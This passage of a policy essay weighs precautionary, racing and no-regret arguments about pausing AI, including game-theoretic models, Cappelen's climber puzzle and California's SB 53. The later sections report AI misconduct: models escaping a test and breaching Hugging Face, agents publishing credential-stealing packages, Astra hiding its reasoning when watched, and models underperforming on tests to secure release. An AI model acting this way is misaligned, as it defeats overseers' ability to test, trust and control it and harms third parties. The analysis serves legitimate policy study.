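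In *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, Boyer-Kassem (2017) challenges Peterson's premises. Someone who thinks that no ordinary benefit can be weighed against a catastrophe may reject the assumption about making up for the risk. Boyer-Kassem also denies that Peterson's formula captures the principle. Randall adds that Peterson assumes a complete list of outcomes and at least a rough idea of which are more likely, whereas the principle is for people who have neither. In any case, an official must compare likelihoods to apply Peterson's version, so it would not spare her the dispute about the risk.

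### Small risks that add up

A threshold creates a different problem when a danger builds up gradually. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh raises it in her reply to Cappelen and colleagues, who think an accident is more likely than careful reflection to produce a ban on powerful AI. She agrees, partly because the precautionary principle may never require a ban. As she states the principle, decision-makers should not choose a policy with a "suitable likelihood" of very serious harm. But each new AI system may add so little risk that no single decision reaches that threshold.

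Suppose the threshold is a 1% chance of catastrophe and each release adds 0.01%. Each release is then far below the threshold, but 200 of them together bring a chance of almost 2%. A regulator who considers the releases one at a time will allow them all, while one who considers them as a single policy will stop them. Vredenburgh, following the philosopher Johanna Thoma, says the principle doesn't determine which approach is right. She adds that because the two approaches lead to different decisions, nobody can defend a decision by saying it is right under both.

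She thinks the problem is especially clear for dangers that grow as organisations come to depend on many connected AI systems. She compares these dangers to a financial crisis, in which banks gradually become less resilient until one shock brings many of them down. Early accidents may not serve as a warning, because the system absorbs them until it reaches a tipping point. She recommends testing how well whole systems would withstand a shock, as central banks have done since the last financial crisis.

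Vredenburgh also says that the principle is likely to *require* each release, because the benefits are significant and the added risk is tiny. This seems too strong. The principle as she states it neither forbids nor requires anything below its threshold, so a regulator would need some other reason to approve the release.

An expected-value rule has no threshold, so it avoids the problem. If a catastrophe is worth −100,000, each release that adds a 0.01% risk has an expected loss of about 10. If each brings benefits worth 5, the regulator should reject every release individually and all 200 together. But she can't do this calculation without an estimate of the risk.

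### A duty in international law

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that governments already have a legal duty to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. They hold that the precautionary principle has become a general principle of international law and that it extends beyond the environment, where it began. They connect this principle to the right to life, which obliges governments not to kill people and also to protect them from threats. The United Nations Human Rights Committee has applied that duty to "reasonably foreseeable threats", including ones that never materialise.

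Druzin and colleagues stress that experts generally agree the risk from AI is above zero, but the legal authorities they rely on require more than that. In 2011, a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that governments must take precautions when the evidence is insufficient but there are "plausible indications of potential risks". The chamber set no numerical threshold for plausibility, but Druzin and colleagues think the warnings of many leading AI researchers are enough to meet the standard.

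Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that several authorities contradict their position. A World Trade Organization panel observed in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a general principle of law. Arie Trouwborst, a scholar they cite, argued in 2007 that the principle applied only to the environment. The European Court of Human Rights has sometimes required a "real and immediate risk" to someone's life before finding that a government should have acted. Druzin and colleagues reply that courts have since moved towards a broader duty, but their best examples concern pollution, climate change and industrial hazards, where judges had some experience of the harm. On a weaker reading, the principle allows, but does not require, governments to restrict a product while the science is uncertain.

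Druzin and colleagues also answer John McGinnis, who opposes regulating AI for extinction risk now because AI's benefits are certain and experts do not agree that the danger exists. They point out that even Sunstein accepts an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" for potential catastrophes to which nobody can assign probabilities. In such cases he wants regulators to look for the cheapest way of achieving their aim instead of weighing all the costs against the benefits. But this principle does not help a legislator who trusts the surveys of AI researchers, because they give her a probability. It also gives her no way to judge whether the aim is worth the cost of the cheapest measure.

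A pause would have to meet the same test of cost-effectiveness. A government that followed Sunstein would choose a checkpoint rule over a pause if the rule made people just as safe at a lower cost. Druzin and colleagues leave open what form regulation should take. The European Court has required governments to regulate the licensing, operation, security and supervision of dangerous activities in general, and a government could do all of that for AI without a pause.

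## Arguments of the same form for opposite conclusions

People have also used either-way reasoning to argue against precautions. The cyclist who concluded that she should never lock her bicycle was repeating what philosophers call the *idle argument*, which appears in Cicero's *On Fate* and Origen's *Against Celsus*. In the ancient version, someone who is ill wonders whether to call a doctor.

1. If you are fated to recover, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor.
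2. If you are fated not to recover, you will not recover whether or not you call one.
3. You are fated either to recover or not to recover.

Therefore there is no point in calling a doctor.

The argument is directed against fatalism, the doctrine that fate determines everything that happens. If fatalism made doctors useless, that would be a good reason to reject it. The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus accepted the doctrine but denied that it has this consequence. He replied that fate settles an event together with the steps that lead to it. A patient fated to recover may also be fated to call the doctor who cures her, which makes the two events *co-fated*. So premise 1 is false of any patient who will recover only because she calls a doctor.

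The philosopher Michael Dummett gave a version that does not mention fate, which Charlow discusses alongside his smoking example. During an air raid in wartime Britain, someone reasons as follows:

1. Either I will die in this raid or I won't.
2. If I will, I will die even if I take precautions, so precautions would be ineffective.
3. If I won't, I will live even if I take none, so precautions would be unnecessary.

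Therefore precautions are pointless.

Premise 1 is now a truth of logic, so the fault must be elsewhere. Stalnaker found it in the reasoning behind premises 2 and 3. If we suppose that she will die, it is *reasonable* to conclude that precautions would not save her. But this does not follow logically, because staying in bed may be the reason she will die. A proof by cases needs a conclusion that follows logically from each supposition, so a merely reasonable one is not enough.

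Charlow also mentions a simpler answer, for which he cites A. J. Ayer and John Hospers. Sensible precautions always have a point, which is to reduce risk, so premises 2 and 3 are false. Suppose that going to a shelter lowers the chance of death from 4% to 1% and never kills anyone who would have lived at home. Of 100 people who go, one dies, three live because they went, and 96 would have lived anyway but could not have known that beforehand.

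Some people argue against pausing AI in the same way. They say that if AI is going to destroy us, a pause won't save us, and if it isn't, we don't need one. This fails as the smoker's argument did, because a pause can change whether AI destroys us.

### Racing whatever the rival does

A more serious argument concludes that a country should race to build powerful AI. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said in September 2026 that laboratories should be accountable for what they create but that it was important to stay ahead of China, as Qi (2026) reported in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*. In 2024 the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that a country a few months behind might stay behind permanently, so any treaty would be very unstable. One can turn this worry into an either-way argument:

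1. If the rival races, we do better by racing, because otherwise the rival wins.
2. If the rival holds back, we do better by racing, because then we win.
3. The rival will either race or hold back.

Therefore we should race.

Not everyone who favours racing needs premise 2, because on some views the case for racing depends on what the rival does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), who criticise the racing view in *Against racing to AGI*, list as one of its assumptions that some other country is already racing or is likely to start. On this view, the United States would have no urgent need to build AGI quickly if China had no plans to do so.

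*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) works out when both premises hold. In its model, two countries choose at the same time whether to develop AGI at a normal speed or accelerate by neglecting safety. The country that develops AGI first receives *A*, and the other receives a smaller benefit, *B*. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*. If either accelerates, both suffer a harm *c*, which stands for dangers such as losing control of the AI. Our expected payoffs are as follows.

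| | Rival goes at normal speed | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| We go at normal speed | ½(*A* + *B*) | *xA* + (1 − *x*)*B* − *c* |
| We accelerate | (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c* | ½(*A* + *B*) − *c* |

In the right column, accelerating gains (½ − *x*)(*A* − *B*), which is always positive. The harm makes no difference there, because the rival has already caused it. In the left column, accelerating gains the same amount minus *c*. Accelerating therefore dominates if

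(½ − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

For illustration, let *A* be 10, *B* be 2 and *x* be 0.2, so that the left side of the formula is 2.4.

| | Rival normal, *c* = 1 | Rival accelerates, *c* = 1 | Rival normal, *c* = 4 | Rival accelerates, *c* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| We go at normal speed | 6 | 2.6 | 6 | −0.4 |
| We accelerate | 7.4 | 5 | 4.4 | 2 |

When the harm is 1, accelerating is better whatever the rival does. The rival faces the same payoffs, so both accelerate and each gets 5, although each would have got 6 if neither had. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*. The dominance reasoning is correct because neither country's choice affects the other's. But neither country can make both go at normal speed by itself. A treaty with inspections would change the problem, because each country could then make its restraint conditional on the other's, and the rival's choice would depend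 on ours.

When the harm is 4, premise 2 is false. Each country prefers to go at normal speed if the other does, and to accelerate if the other accelerates. Either result is stable, meaning that neither country gains by changing its choice alone. The countries' problem is to reassure each other that they will go at normal speed.

Restraint can also be the better choice at the lower harm if the countries choose repeatedly. Suppose AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, and each country goes at normal speed until it sees the other accelerate, then accelerates for good. If we ignore any benefits from weaker AI along the way, continued restraint is worth 6. A country that accelerates has a 10% chance of getting 7.4 and a 90% chance of starting a race worth 5, for an average of 5.24. It would gain by accelerating only if AGI had more than about a 42% chance of arriving in each round.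 But the threat of retaliation works only if each country can tell what the other is doing.

### When winning could be fatal

The forum post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* gives a simpler test of premise 2. Let winning the race be worth *W*, and suppose that the winner loses control of its AI with probability *q*, which costs both countries *D*. If neither builds the AI, each gets 0. Against a rival that holds back, racing is worth (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*, so it is better than holding back only if

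*q* < *W* / (*W* + *D*)

If doom from losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, the limit on the chance of doom is 10%. The post uses this to answer Hunter Ash, who wrote that deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is well above 50%. The limit exceeds 50% only for someone who thinks the benefit of winning is greater than the harm of doom.

The formula doesn't include how bad it would be to lose the race. Fear of losing is a good reason to accept premise 1, but premise 2 is about a rival that has stopped. Someone who defends racing in that case has to show that the prize is worth the risk.

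The prize might be large enough that both countries prefer a race to a mutual halt. This can happen if the risk is low and winning would help a country more than losing would hurt it. Game theorists call this *deadlock*, and in this case following the dominance argument leaves neither country worse off than a mutual halt would. One reader of the post pointed out that leaders who expect superintelligence to save them from dying of old age might value victory very highly, much as Bostrom's patient would.

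Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the usual reasons for racing are reasons not to race. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and states care most about survival, a race raises the risk of war between great powers, loss of control, and damage to liberal democracy. They conclude that states face a problem of trust rather than a prisoner's dilemma. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) instead describes a "suicide region", in which countries race even though each expects a loss, because leading still seems better than following. Voluntary pauses are unlikely to work there because they don't change the payoffs.

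### A model of a moratorium

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask when two self-interested states would both stop racing towards superintelligence. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition. Their model has a *frontrunner* and a *laggard*, separated by a capability gap Δ, and each state either races or pauses.

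A safe win is worth 1 to a state and a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is now the *winner's advantage*. *W* runs from 0, where losing is as good as winning, to 1, where the loser gets nothing. A winner that raced has a 15% chance of losing control of its superintelligence, which lowers each state's payoff by *C*, while a winner that paused has no such risk. *C* can be greater than 1, so a catastrophe can be much worse than geopolitical defeat.

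The last variable is *technological uncertainty*, σ. If both states make the same choice, the frontrunner's chance of winning is

*P* = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−Δ/σ</sup>)

Racing against a state that has paused multiplies the odds of winning by *e*<sup>0.15/σ</sup>. This raises an evenly matched state's chance of winning from 50% to 82% if σ is 0.1, but only to 68% if σ is 0.2, so a larger σ gives less reason to race.

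If the rival pauses, a state does at least as well by pausing too when

*C* ≥ (*W*/0.15)(1 − *e*<sup>−0.15/σ</sup>)(1 − *P*) − 1

where *P* is that state's own chance of winning when both do the same. A mutual pause is stable when this holds for both states. A similar formula gives the higher cost at which a state should pause even if its rival races. For evenly matched states, the two formulas give these thresholds:

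| | Pausing is best if the rival pauses | Pausing is best even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| *W* = 1, σ = 0.1 | *C* above 1.6 | *C* above 8.9 |
| *W* = 1, σ = 0.2 | *C* above 0.8 | *C* above 2.2 |
| *W* = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | *C* above 0.8 | *C* above 5.9 |

A smaller prize for winning and a less predictable race both make a mutual pause easier to sustain. In the top row, racing dominates if *C* is 1 and pausing dominates if *C* is 10. If *C* is 5, neither dominates, and each state should do whatever it expects the other to do. Roussel and colleagues call these three situations Preemption, Safe Harmony and Trust, respectively. Mutual trust may be hard to establish, because Chinese experts whom Qi quotes see even the American calls to slow down as part of an effort to contain China.

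A large gap creates a fourth situation, Subversion, in which the frontrunner pauses but the laggard races to catch up. With *W* at 1, σ at 0.1 and a gap of 0.2, this happens when *C* is between about 1.4 and 3.6. Above 3.6, the laggard also prefers to pause once the frontrunner has done so. The laggard needs a higher *C* before it prefers to pause because it has less chance of winning if both pause, and so has more to gain from racing.

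The dominance arguments in this model still depend on probabilities. They hold whatever the rival does, but the value of every outcome in which the winner has raced includes the 15% chance of losing control. Someone who thought the risk was much smaller would favour a pause only if *C* were higher.

The model's assumptions also favor pausing. A state that pauses can still win, and its superintelligence is then perfectly safe, so "pause" here is closer to slow, careful development than to a permanent halt. The only drawback of delay is a lower chance of beating a rival that races. If *W* is 0, states should pause even if losing control does them no harm, because the model omits the deaths Bostrom expects during the delay. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible at all, but in their equations one of the two states always wins.

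They also note that, for simplicity, the model has the states choose only once and the loser never build its own system. They expect adding more states would make a mutual pause harder to sustain. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that risks that accumulate along the way could give countries another reason to cooperate.

Roussel and colleagues think that governments' estimates of *C* are rising. They cite the 28 countries that signed a declaration on AI risk at Bletchley Park in 2023, the safety institutes that several governments then founded, and polls showing public concern. This is evidence that people take the danger more seriously, but it is weaker evidence that estimates of *C* are rising, because *C* compares the harm of losing control with the value of winning, and governments may also have come to value winning more highly.

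### The doomed climber

A third argument opposes many safety measures even if AI is extremely dangerous. In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet up and asks for chalk to improve her grip.

1. She will certainly fall.
2. The higher she is when she falls, the worse the fall will be.
3. With chalk, she will fall from higher up.

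Therefore we should not give her the chalk.

The same argument fits in a decision table, with a column for each height from which she might fall without chalk. The chalk makes the fall worse in every column, so withholding it dominates. The same reasoning applies to an AI system that keeps becoming more powerful and is sure to fail eventually, because a safety measure that delays the first failure means the system is more powerful when it fails.

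Few people are certain of all three premises, so Cappelen and his co-authors give a version that replaces some of the certainty with expectations:

1. A safety failure will occur. They define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. We should expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if we introduce safety measures than if we don't.
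4. If we expect an action to make things worse, we shouldn't do it.

Therefore we should not introduce the safety measures.

This version allows for luck: spikes and pillows on the ground may sometimes make a short fall worse than a long one, but the long fall is still worse on average. Cappelen and his co-authors offer the argument as a puzzle, because its premises are plausible but almost nobody accepts its conclusion. They do not apply it to sterilising surgical instruments or locking doors, since sterile instruments do not become more dangerous over time and locks do not make burglars more powerful.

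### Three replies

Cappelen and his co-authors consider three replies. *Optimists* deny premise 1 because they think safety can improve faster than danger grows. Making failures rarer is not enough, since a longer wait would make the next failure worse. Cappelen and his co-authors doubt that anything better is achievable, because safety depends on fallible people and devices. Near-perfect safety also takes precise control, while a powerful system can do enormous damage without aiming at anything. Even if safety and danger stayed roughly level, chance would sometimes put danger ahead, and a late failure would be worse than an early one.

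These are reasons to expect failures, but the argument needs premise 1 to be nearly certain. Suppose a low fall is worth −1, a high fall −20, and reaching the top 0. The chalk is then worth giving only if it cuts the chance of a fall from 100% to below 5%, so the argument holds even if there is considerable doubt. If reaching the top is worth 20, however, the chalk is worth giving if the chance of a fall is below about 52%. A low fall also matters less to the comparison if the climber can stop on a ledge. *AI Survival Stories*, which Cappelen and Hawthorne wrote with Goldstein, includes two such possibilities: a technical limit on AI and a ban on making it more powerful.

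*Mitigators* deny premise 2. They would limit what a failing AI system can damage, as a net under the climber would limit the harm from a fall. Cappelen and his co-authors reply that undoing harm is often harder than preventing it, and that mitigation can also change when failures happen. Suppose the damage from a failure is the square of the number of years before it occurs. A failure after ten years does 100 units of damage, while a failure equally likely to come after five or fifteen years does 125 on average, although the average wait is the same. But they concede that some measures both help prevent failures and limit the damage. For example, handles on the rock let the climber go higher, and she can grab them to slow her fall.

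*Holists* consider later failures as well as the first. Cappelen and his co-authors imagine a terrorist who plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000. We can save only the village. We should obviously save it, even though the first successful attack then kills 30,000 people instead of 2,000, because the total falls from 432,000 to 430,000. They describe holism as an objection to premise 3, but this example counts against premise 2, since the option with the worse first failure has the better result overall.

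They answer that AI may not fit the example. The later disasters might not happen, and an early disaster might lead people to prevent them. Safety measures might also attract investment and bring the final disaster forward. Other holists think that people would learn more from a larger failure, or that AI's benefits would outweigh even a final catastrophe. Cappelen and his co-authors find both views too hopeful, but admit that they have no decisive argument against someone who expects a serious first failure to end the climbing for good.

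### Which measures are like chalk?

In a forum discussion of Cappelen and colleagues' paper, one reader objected that premise 1 assumes the conclusion. Another pointed out that the main measure many safety advocates want is a halt, which the climbing example fits poorly. Halting training is like keeping the climber where she is, so premise 3 does not apply to it. The argument may even support a halt, since Cappelen and his colleagues list bans on some AI research and restrictions on hardware among its possible consequences. Delaying a release to repair a system is more like giving the climber chalk, because fixing current faults may help the company build a more powerful system later.

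Premise 3 therefore has to be checked for each measure. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) model a company that builds a general-purpose AI system and specialists who adapt it for particular uses. In their model, weak safety rules that bind only the specialists can backfire, but suitable standards for both the company and the specialists make the system safer and more capable than it would be without regulation.

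A later dispute over *AI Survival Stories* bears on premise 1. Svarc (2025) argues in *Defending Alignment* that *AI Survival Stories* does not show that extremely powerful AI systems would enter into destructive conflict with humanity. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne replied by defending their doubts about alignment, including the claim that AI systems will form goals that conflict with ours. If Svarc is right, a very powerful system might never cause a disaster, and helping the climber would be less reckless than it looks.

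### What a parallel can prove

Both the air-raid argument and the argument for a pause conclude that an action is right because it is right in each of two cases. If this form of argument were enough to justify a pause, it would also be enough to show that nobody should go to a shelter during an air raid. That conclusion is false, so the form alone does not justify a pause.

One bad argument of this form does not refute all the others. The argument for using a bicycle lock that snaps shut by itself still holds, because its premises are true. A critic who compares pausing to staying in bed during an air raid has to show that the two arguments share a fault. They don't if the pause concerns systems that a company has already trained, so the critic then needs a different objection, such as the loss from delay.

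When two dominance arguments reach opposite conclusions about the *same* choice, at least one has a false premise. For example, racing and pausing can't each be better than the other against a rival that has paused. The conflict alone doesn't show which premise is false. In Roussel and colleagues' model, two ministers could face evenly matched states and the values in the top row of the table, but one puts *C* at 1 and the other at 10. Both can reason validly from their own figures, and they will disagree about racing until they agree on how bad losing control would be.

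## Measures said to be worthwhile on every view of the risk

Two ministers who disagree about *C* might still agree on something smaller than a race or a pause. Climate policy uses the term *no-regret measure* for one whose benefits cover its costs even if the danger it guards against is not real, so supporting it doesn't depend on settling such a dispute. Insulating a draughty house is a typical example. If the owner saves more on heating than she pays the builders, she is better off even if carbon emissions are harmless. If they are harmful, she has also helped a little to limit them. Insulating therefore dominates leaving the house as it is, though there may be better ways to spend the money.

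People also use the term more loosely, so it can stand for any of three claims:

1. The measure pays for itself even without the danger.
2. The measure is cheap.
3. People who disagree about the danger all accept the measure.

Only the first claim implies that the measure dominates doing nothing. Suppose a safety rule gains 20 if the company's systems are dangerous and loses 0.01 if they are safe, on the scale where releasing safe systems is worth 10. Its break-even probability is about 0.05%, so the legislator who puts the risk at 25% and the one who puts it at one in a thousand should both vote for it. A third legislator who puts the risk at one in a million should vote against it, even though the rule loses little if the systems are safe and the other two accept it.

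People can also support the same measure for unrelated reasons. Stephen Casper, who studies AI policy, supports a pause although he worries relatively little about extinction. He fears that a few companies will control very powerful AI and leave the public weak and dependent. Liron Shapira, who interviews him in *This Harvard Prof Says AI Alignment Will BACKFIRE*, wants a pause because he expects AI to become extremely powerful before anyone has done enough to align it. Their agreement doesn't show that a pause would be harmless if both fears were mistaken.

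### Resilience

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread gradually, as electricity did. They don't think anyone can estimate the risk of a catastrophe well enough to base policy on it, because there are no similar past events to count and no precise models of the danger. They want policymakers to choose measures that will help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them prove wrong. Their general strategy is *resilience*, which means preparing society to absorb shocks and limit the damage, and they divide it into four kinds of measure.

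| Kind of measure | Examples |
|---|---|
| Strengthening society in general | Protecting the free press and fair labour markets |
| Building knowledge and skills | Research on risks, transparency rules, technical experts in government |
| Preparing for particular harms | Early warning systems, better cyber defences, incident reports |
| Spreading AI and its regulation widely | Open release of models, more competition, several regulators instead of one |

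Narayanan and Kapoor call the first three kinds "no regret". They say the fourth would help if AI develops as they expect, but might make a superintelligence harder to control. They still recommend pursuing it cautiously and being ready to change course. That recommendation makes sense only if superintelligence is unlikely or distant enough, so it depends on the kind of estimate they want to avoid.

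The clearest examples are measures that also protect people from dangers unrelated to AI. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan propose better screening of orders for synthetic biological material, and testing the computer defences of schools, hospitals and power grids. These measures make attacks harder whether or not AI makes attackers more capable, because they also work against criminals and terrorists who don't use AI.

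Kapoor and Narayanan say resilience needs significant investment but give no figure. To show that screening is worth its cost even without AI, someone would have to estimate how likely an ordinary biological attack is and how many attacks screening would prevent. A no-regret argument therefore still requires estimating probabilities, but for older dangers that people have more experience with.

Their evidence that resilience works comes from the history of computer security. For years, anyone has been able to download tools that find software flaws on a scale no person could match. Defenders gained more from these tools than attackers did, partly because they had better access to the systems they were testing. The change still caused disruption, and for a while 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites.

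The attackers in this history were people. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project predicts that within two to ten years AI will start improving itself and become capable of things Narayanan and Kapoor assume it cannot do. Better hospital defences might do very little against such a system. They would still be worth having if their other benefits justified them, but most of the danger would remain.

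Governments may also fail to carry out the measures. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the American government has done little so far. Resilience requires legislators to provide money and many agencies to work together, whereas a president can restrict a few companies with a single order. Anyone who proposes resilience instead of a restriction should allow for the chance that the resilience measures are never carried out.

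### What two opposing camps both accept

*AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI surpasses people within a few years, disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* about almost everything in the long run. But *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Asterisk, 2025), written jointly by the two sides, calls for developers to disclose their safety precautions, independent auditors to test systems during and after training, and governments to hire people who understand the technology. It also calls for stronger protection for whistleblowers and for outside researchers who look for faults. It describes many such actions as sensible in any possible future.

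This is good evidence that the measures are worthwhile however fast AI develops. It is weaker evidence that they would be worthwhile if AI were safe, because both groups believe that alignment is unsolved and that tests will often miss misaligned behaviour. Nobody in the discussion argued that there is nothing to worry about.

Not everyone who worries about AI accepts the whole list. Both groups favour investing in alignment research, but Casper would campaign against research on aligning superintelligent systems with their creators' goals, because it could strengthen the companies whose power he fears.

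Another proposal, *Radical Optionality*, recommends that governments build the capacity to respond to a wide range of futures. It assumes there is a real possibility that within ten years AI will change the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. A legislator who thought this almost impossible would have much less reason to pay for the new capacity.

### Rules that produce evidence

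Other measures are meant to reveal how dangerous AI is. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) distinguish *substantive* regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, from *process* regulation, which governs how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is process regulation. Casper and colleagues accept that ignorance can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules at once, because those rules reduce the ignorance.

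Casper and colleagues list 15 aims that they call "risk-agnostic", meaning that the aims do not depend on which risks are real. Governments could require developers to register their most advanced models, submit to outside risk assessments, document how they would shut a system down, and report serious incidents. Required records matter because companies otherwise have a reason not to write dangers down. The paper quotes legal advice warning firms that an engineer's email about a possible fault may help the other side in a lawsuit.

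Evidence lets people find out earlier if AI is dangerous, while they can still do something about it, and may prevent a needless restriction if AI is safe. In the running example, a year's pause loses 2 if the systems are safe. If a government has a 30% chance of ordering that pause, and good test results would lower the chance to 20%, the tests are worth 0.2 even though there is no danger. Running them is therefore worthwhile if it loses less than 0.2.

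But this benefit depends on how politicians react. If reports of minor incidents alarmed them and raised the chance of a needless pause to 40%, the same reporting rule would lose 0.2 on top of its cost. Casper and colleagues discuss a similar worry, that process rules are a slippery slope to overreach. They reply that people would adopt later restrictions only because evidence persuaded them to. That is a reasonable defence of gathering evidence, but it assumes people will interpret it fairly well.

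Casper and colleagues also argue that registration imposes only a light burden. They say that if a rule covers too many companies, some will do unnecessary paperwork, which is negligible compared with the long list of possible harms from AI. This comparison supports the claim that the burden is light, but not that registration would be worthwhile without those harms, because nothing would then offset the paperwork.

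They add that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already promised to take some of the most burdensome measures on the list. This suggests that the companies can manage the burden, though it doesn't show how large the burden is. It also means that a law requiring these measures would change less than it seems to, at least until competition led one of the companies to break its promise.

### California's SB 53

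California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, enacts several of these ideas. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) describes its main duties. Developers who have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. They may not retaliate against employees who disclose catastrophic risks. Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for managing such risks and send the state regular summaries of the risks they find in using their models internally.

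The revenue threshold partly answers the objection that regulation entrenches large firms, since smaller developers are exempt from the most demanding duties. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company above the threshold. Such small fines limit the harm from regulation if AI is safe, but they also give a company little financial reason to disclose something embarrassing if AI is dangerous.

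The law requires a large developer to follow its own plan, but the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted that the bill sets no particular standards for what companies disclose. A company could therefore comply by publishing an undemanding plan and following it, which might reassure the public without making anyone safer.

The reporting rules have similar gaps. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from an internal test and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Institute for Law & AI, in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, points out that SB 53 often will not cover such an incident. Theft of a model or loss of control over it counts only if someone dies or is injured, and the category for catastrophes requires dozens of casualties or $1 billion in damage. Another category, for models that deceive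 their developers, applies only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, which is hard to judge.

The institute also notes that large developers have to summarize for the state only the internal risk assessments they choose to make, so a company that investigates less discloses less. An official who receives few warnings can't tell whether the company is safe or hasn't looked for risks. The institute recommends requiring companies to report specified events whether or not anyone is hurt, and to make reasonable efforts to detect incidents.

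There is still little evidence about the effects of such laws. California's first annual report on incidents is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. In Europe, OpenAI told regulators about the Hugging Face breach. But the institute says OpenAI did not report a May incident in which its agents flooded a public library of Ruby software with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. The European reporting rule may not clearly cover cyberattacks that cause no physical damage.

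In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring companies to monitor models during training and testing, Engadget reported in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. OpenAI's support is poor evidence that the rule is cheap for everyone, because OpenAI can evidently bear the cost and a large company may welcome expenses that its smaller rivals can't afford. Narayanan and Kapoor see concentration as a danger in itself, because if many products rely on the same model, an attacker can exploit one weakness in all of them.

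In November, Governor Gavin Newsom announced recommendations for a stronger law (Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026). They include wider incident reporting, compulsory independent testing, a power to order emergency shutdowns, and a power to limit the use of AI to design its own successors. Wider reporting is a small burden if AI is safe. A shutdown power is also a small burden until someone uses it, though a government could misuse it. A limit on self-improvement could delay valuable research, so a legislator who supports wider reporting at almost any level of risk may still need to estimate the risk before voting for the limit.

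Independent testing depends on the quality of the testers. This year, California passed two laws to register outside evaluators and set standards for them, but companies do not have to use these evaluators, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI say they will bring in outside monitors.

### Pausing at a warning sign

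A conditional pause is a rule that a company will stop if a stated warning sign appears and otherwise continue. Like the checkpoint rule, it can treat dangerous and safe systems differently, even though the company adopts it without knowing which kind it has.

The first two rows below repeat the running example with a loss from delay. In the third row, the sign always appears when the systems are dangerous and never when they are safe. In the fourth, it appears for half of the dangerous systems and a tenth of the safe ones.

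| | Dangerous as built | Safe as built |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | −100 | 10 |
| Pause for a year | −47 | 8 |
| Pause only at a perfect sign | −47 | 10 |
| Pause only at an imperfect sign | −73.5 | 9.8 |

With a perfect sign, the conditional pause dominates both alternatives, because it is as good as the plain pause if the systems are dangerous and as good as deploying if they are safe. But someone has to test for the sign. If testing lowers the payoff by 0.1, the conditional pause has a higher expected value than deploying only when the chance of danger is above about 0.19%. The legislator who puts the risk at one in a thousand should then vote against it.

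With the imperfect sign, the conditional pause is the best option if the chance of danger is between about 0.7% and 6.4%. Below that range the company should deploy, and above it the company should pause whatever the tests find. People who think the risk is high therefore have good reason to reject a conditional pause as too weak.

False reassurance can make the rule worse than having no rule. Suppose people trust a system more once it passes the test and give it access to important infrastructure, so that a dangerous system that passes is worth −200 instead of −100. The rule is then worth −123.5 if the systems are dangerous, and deploying without a test is better in both columns. To prevent this, the company would have to keep its other precautions in place after a system passes.

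OpenAI has paused work on its own initiative more than once. It did so after discovering Astra's hacking skills. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados tras el incidente* reported that it also temporarily stopped part of its work on advanced models after the Hugging Face breach. These cases show that a company can stop when it sees a sign of danger, but not that it would stop if a rival were about to overtake it. In the second case, OpenAI stopped only after another company had been attacked.

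### Signals that fail or come too late

A system's behaviour in tests can be misleading in several ways. According to Rodriguez, Astra often recognised that it was being tested, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when researchers told it that someone was reading that reasoning. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

A rule can instead depend on what a system is able to do. A system can't fake finding unknown flaws in widely used software, so a success is hard to dismiss. But Rodriguez notes that models have deliberately done badly on tests after working out that a good score would prevent their release. Companies also decide for themselves which abilities count as dangerous, and can change their minds. She would rather have an independent body set and enforce the limits.

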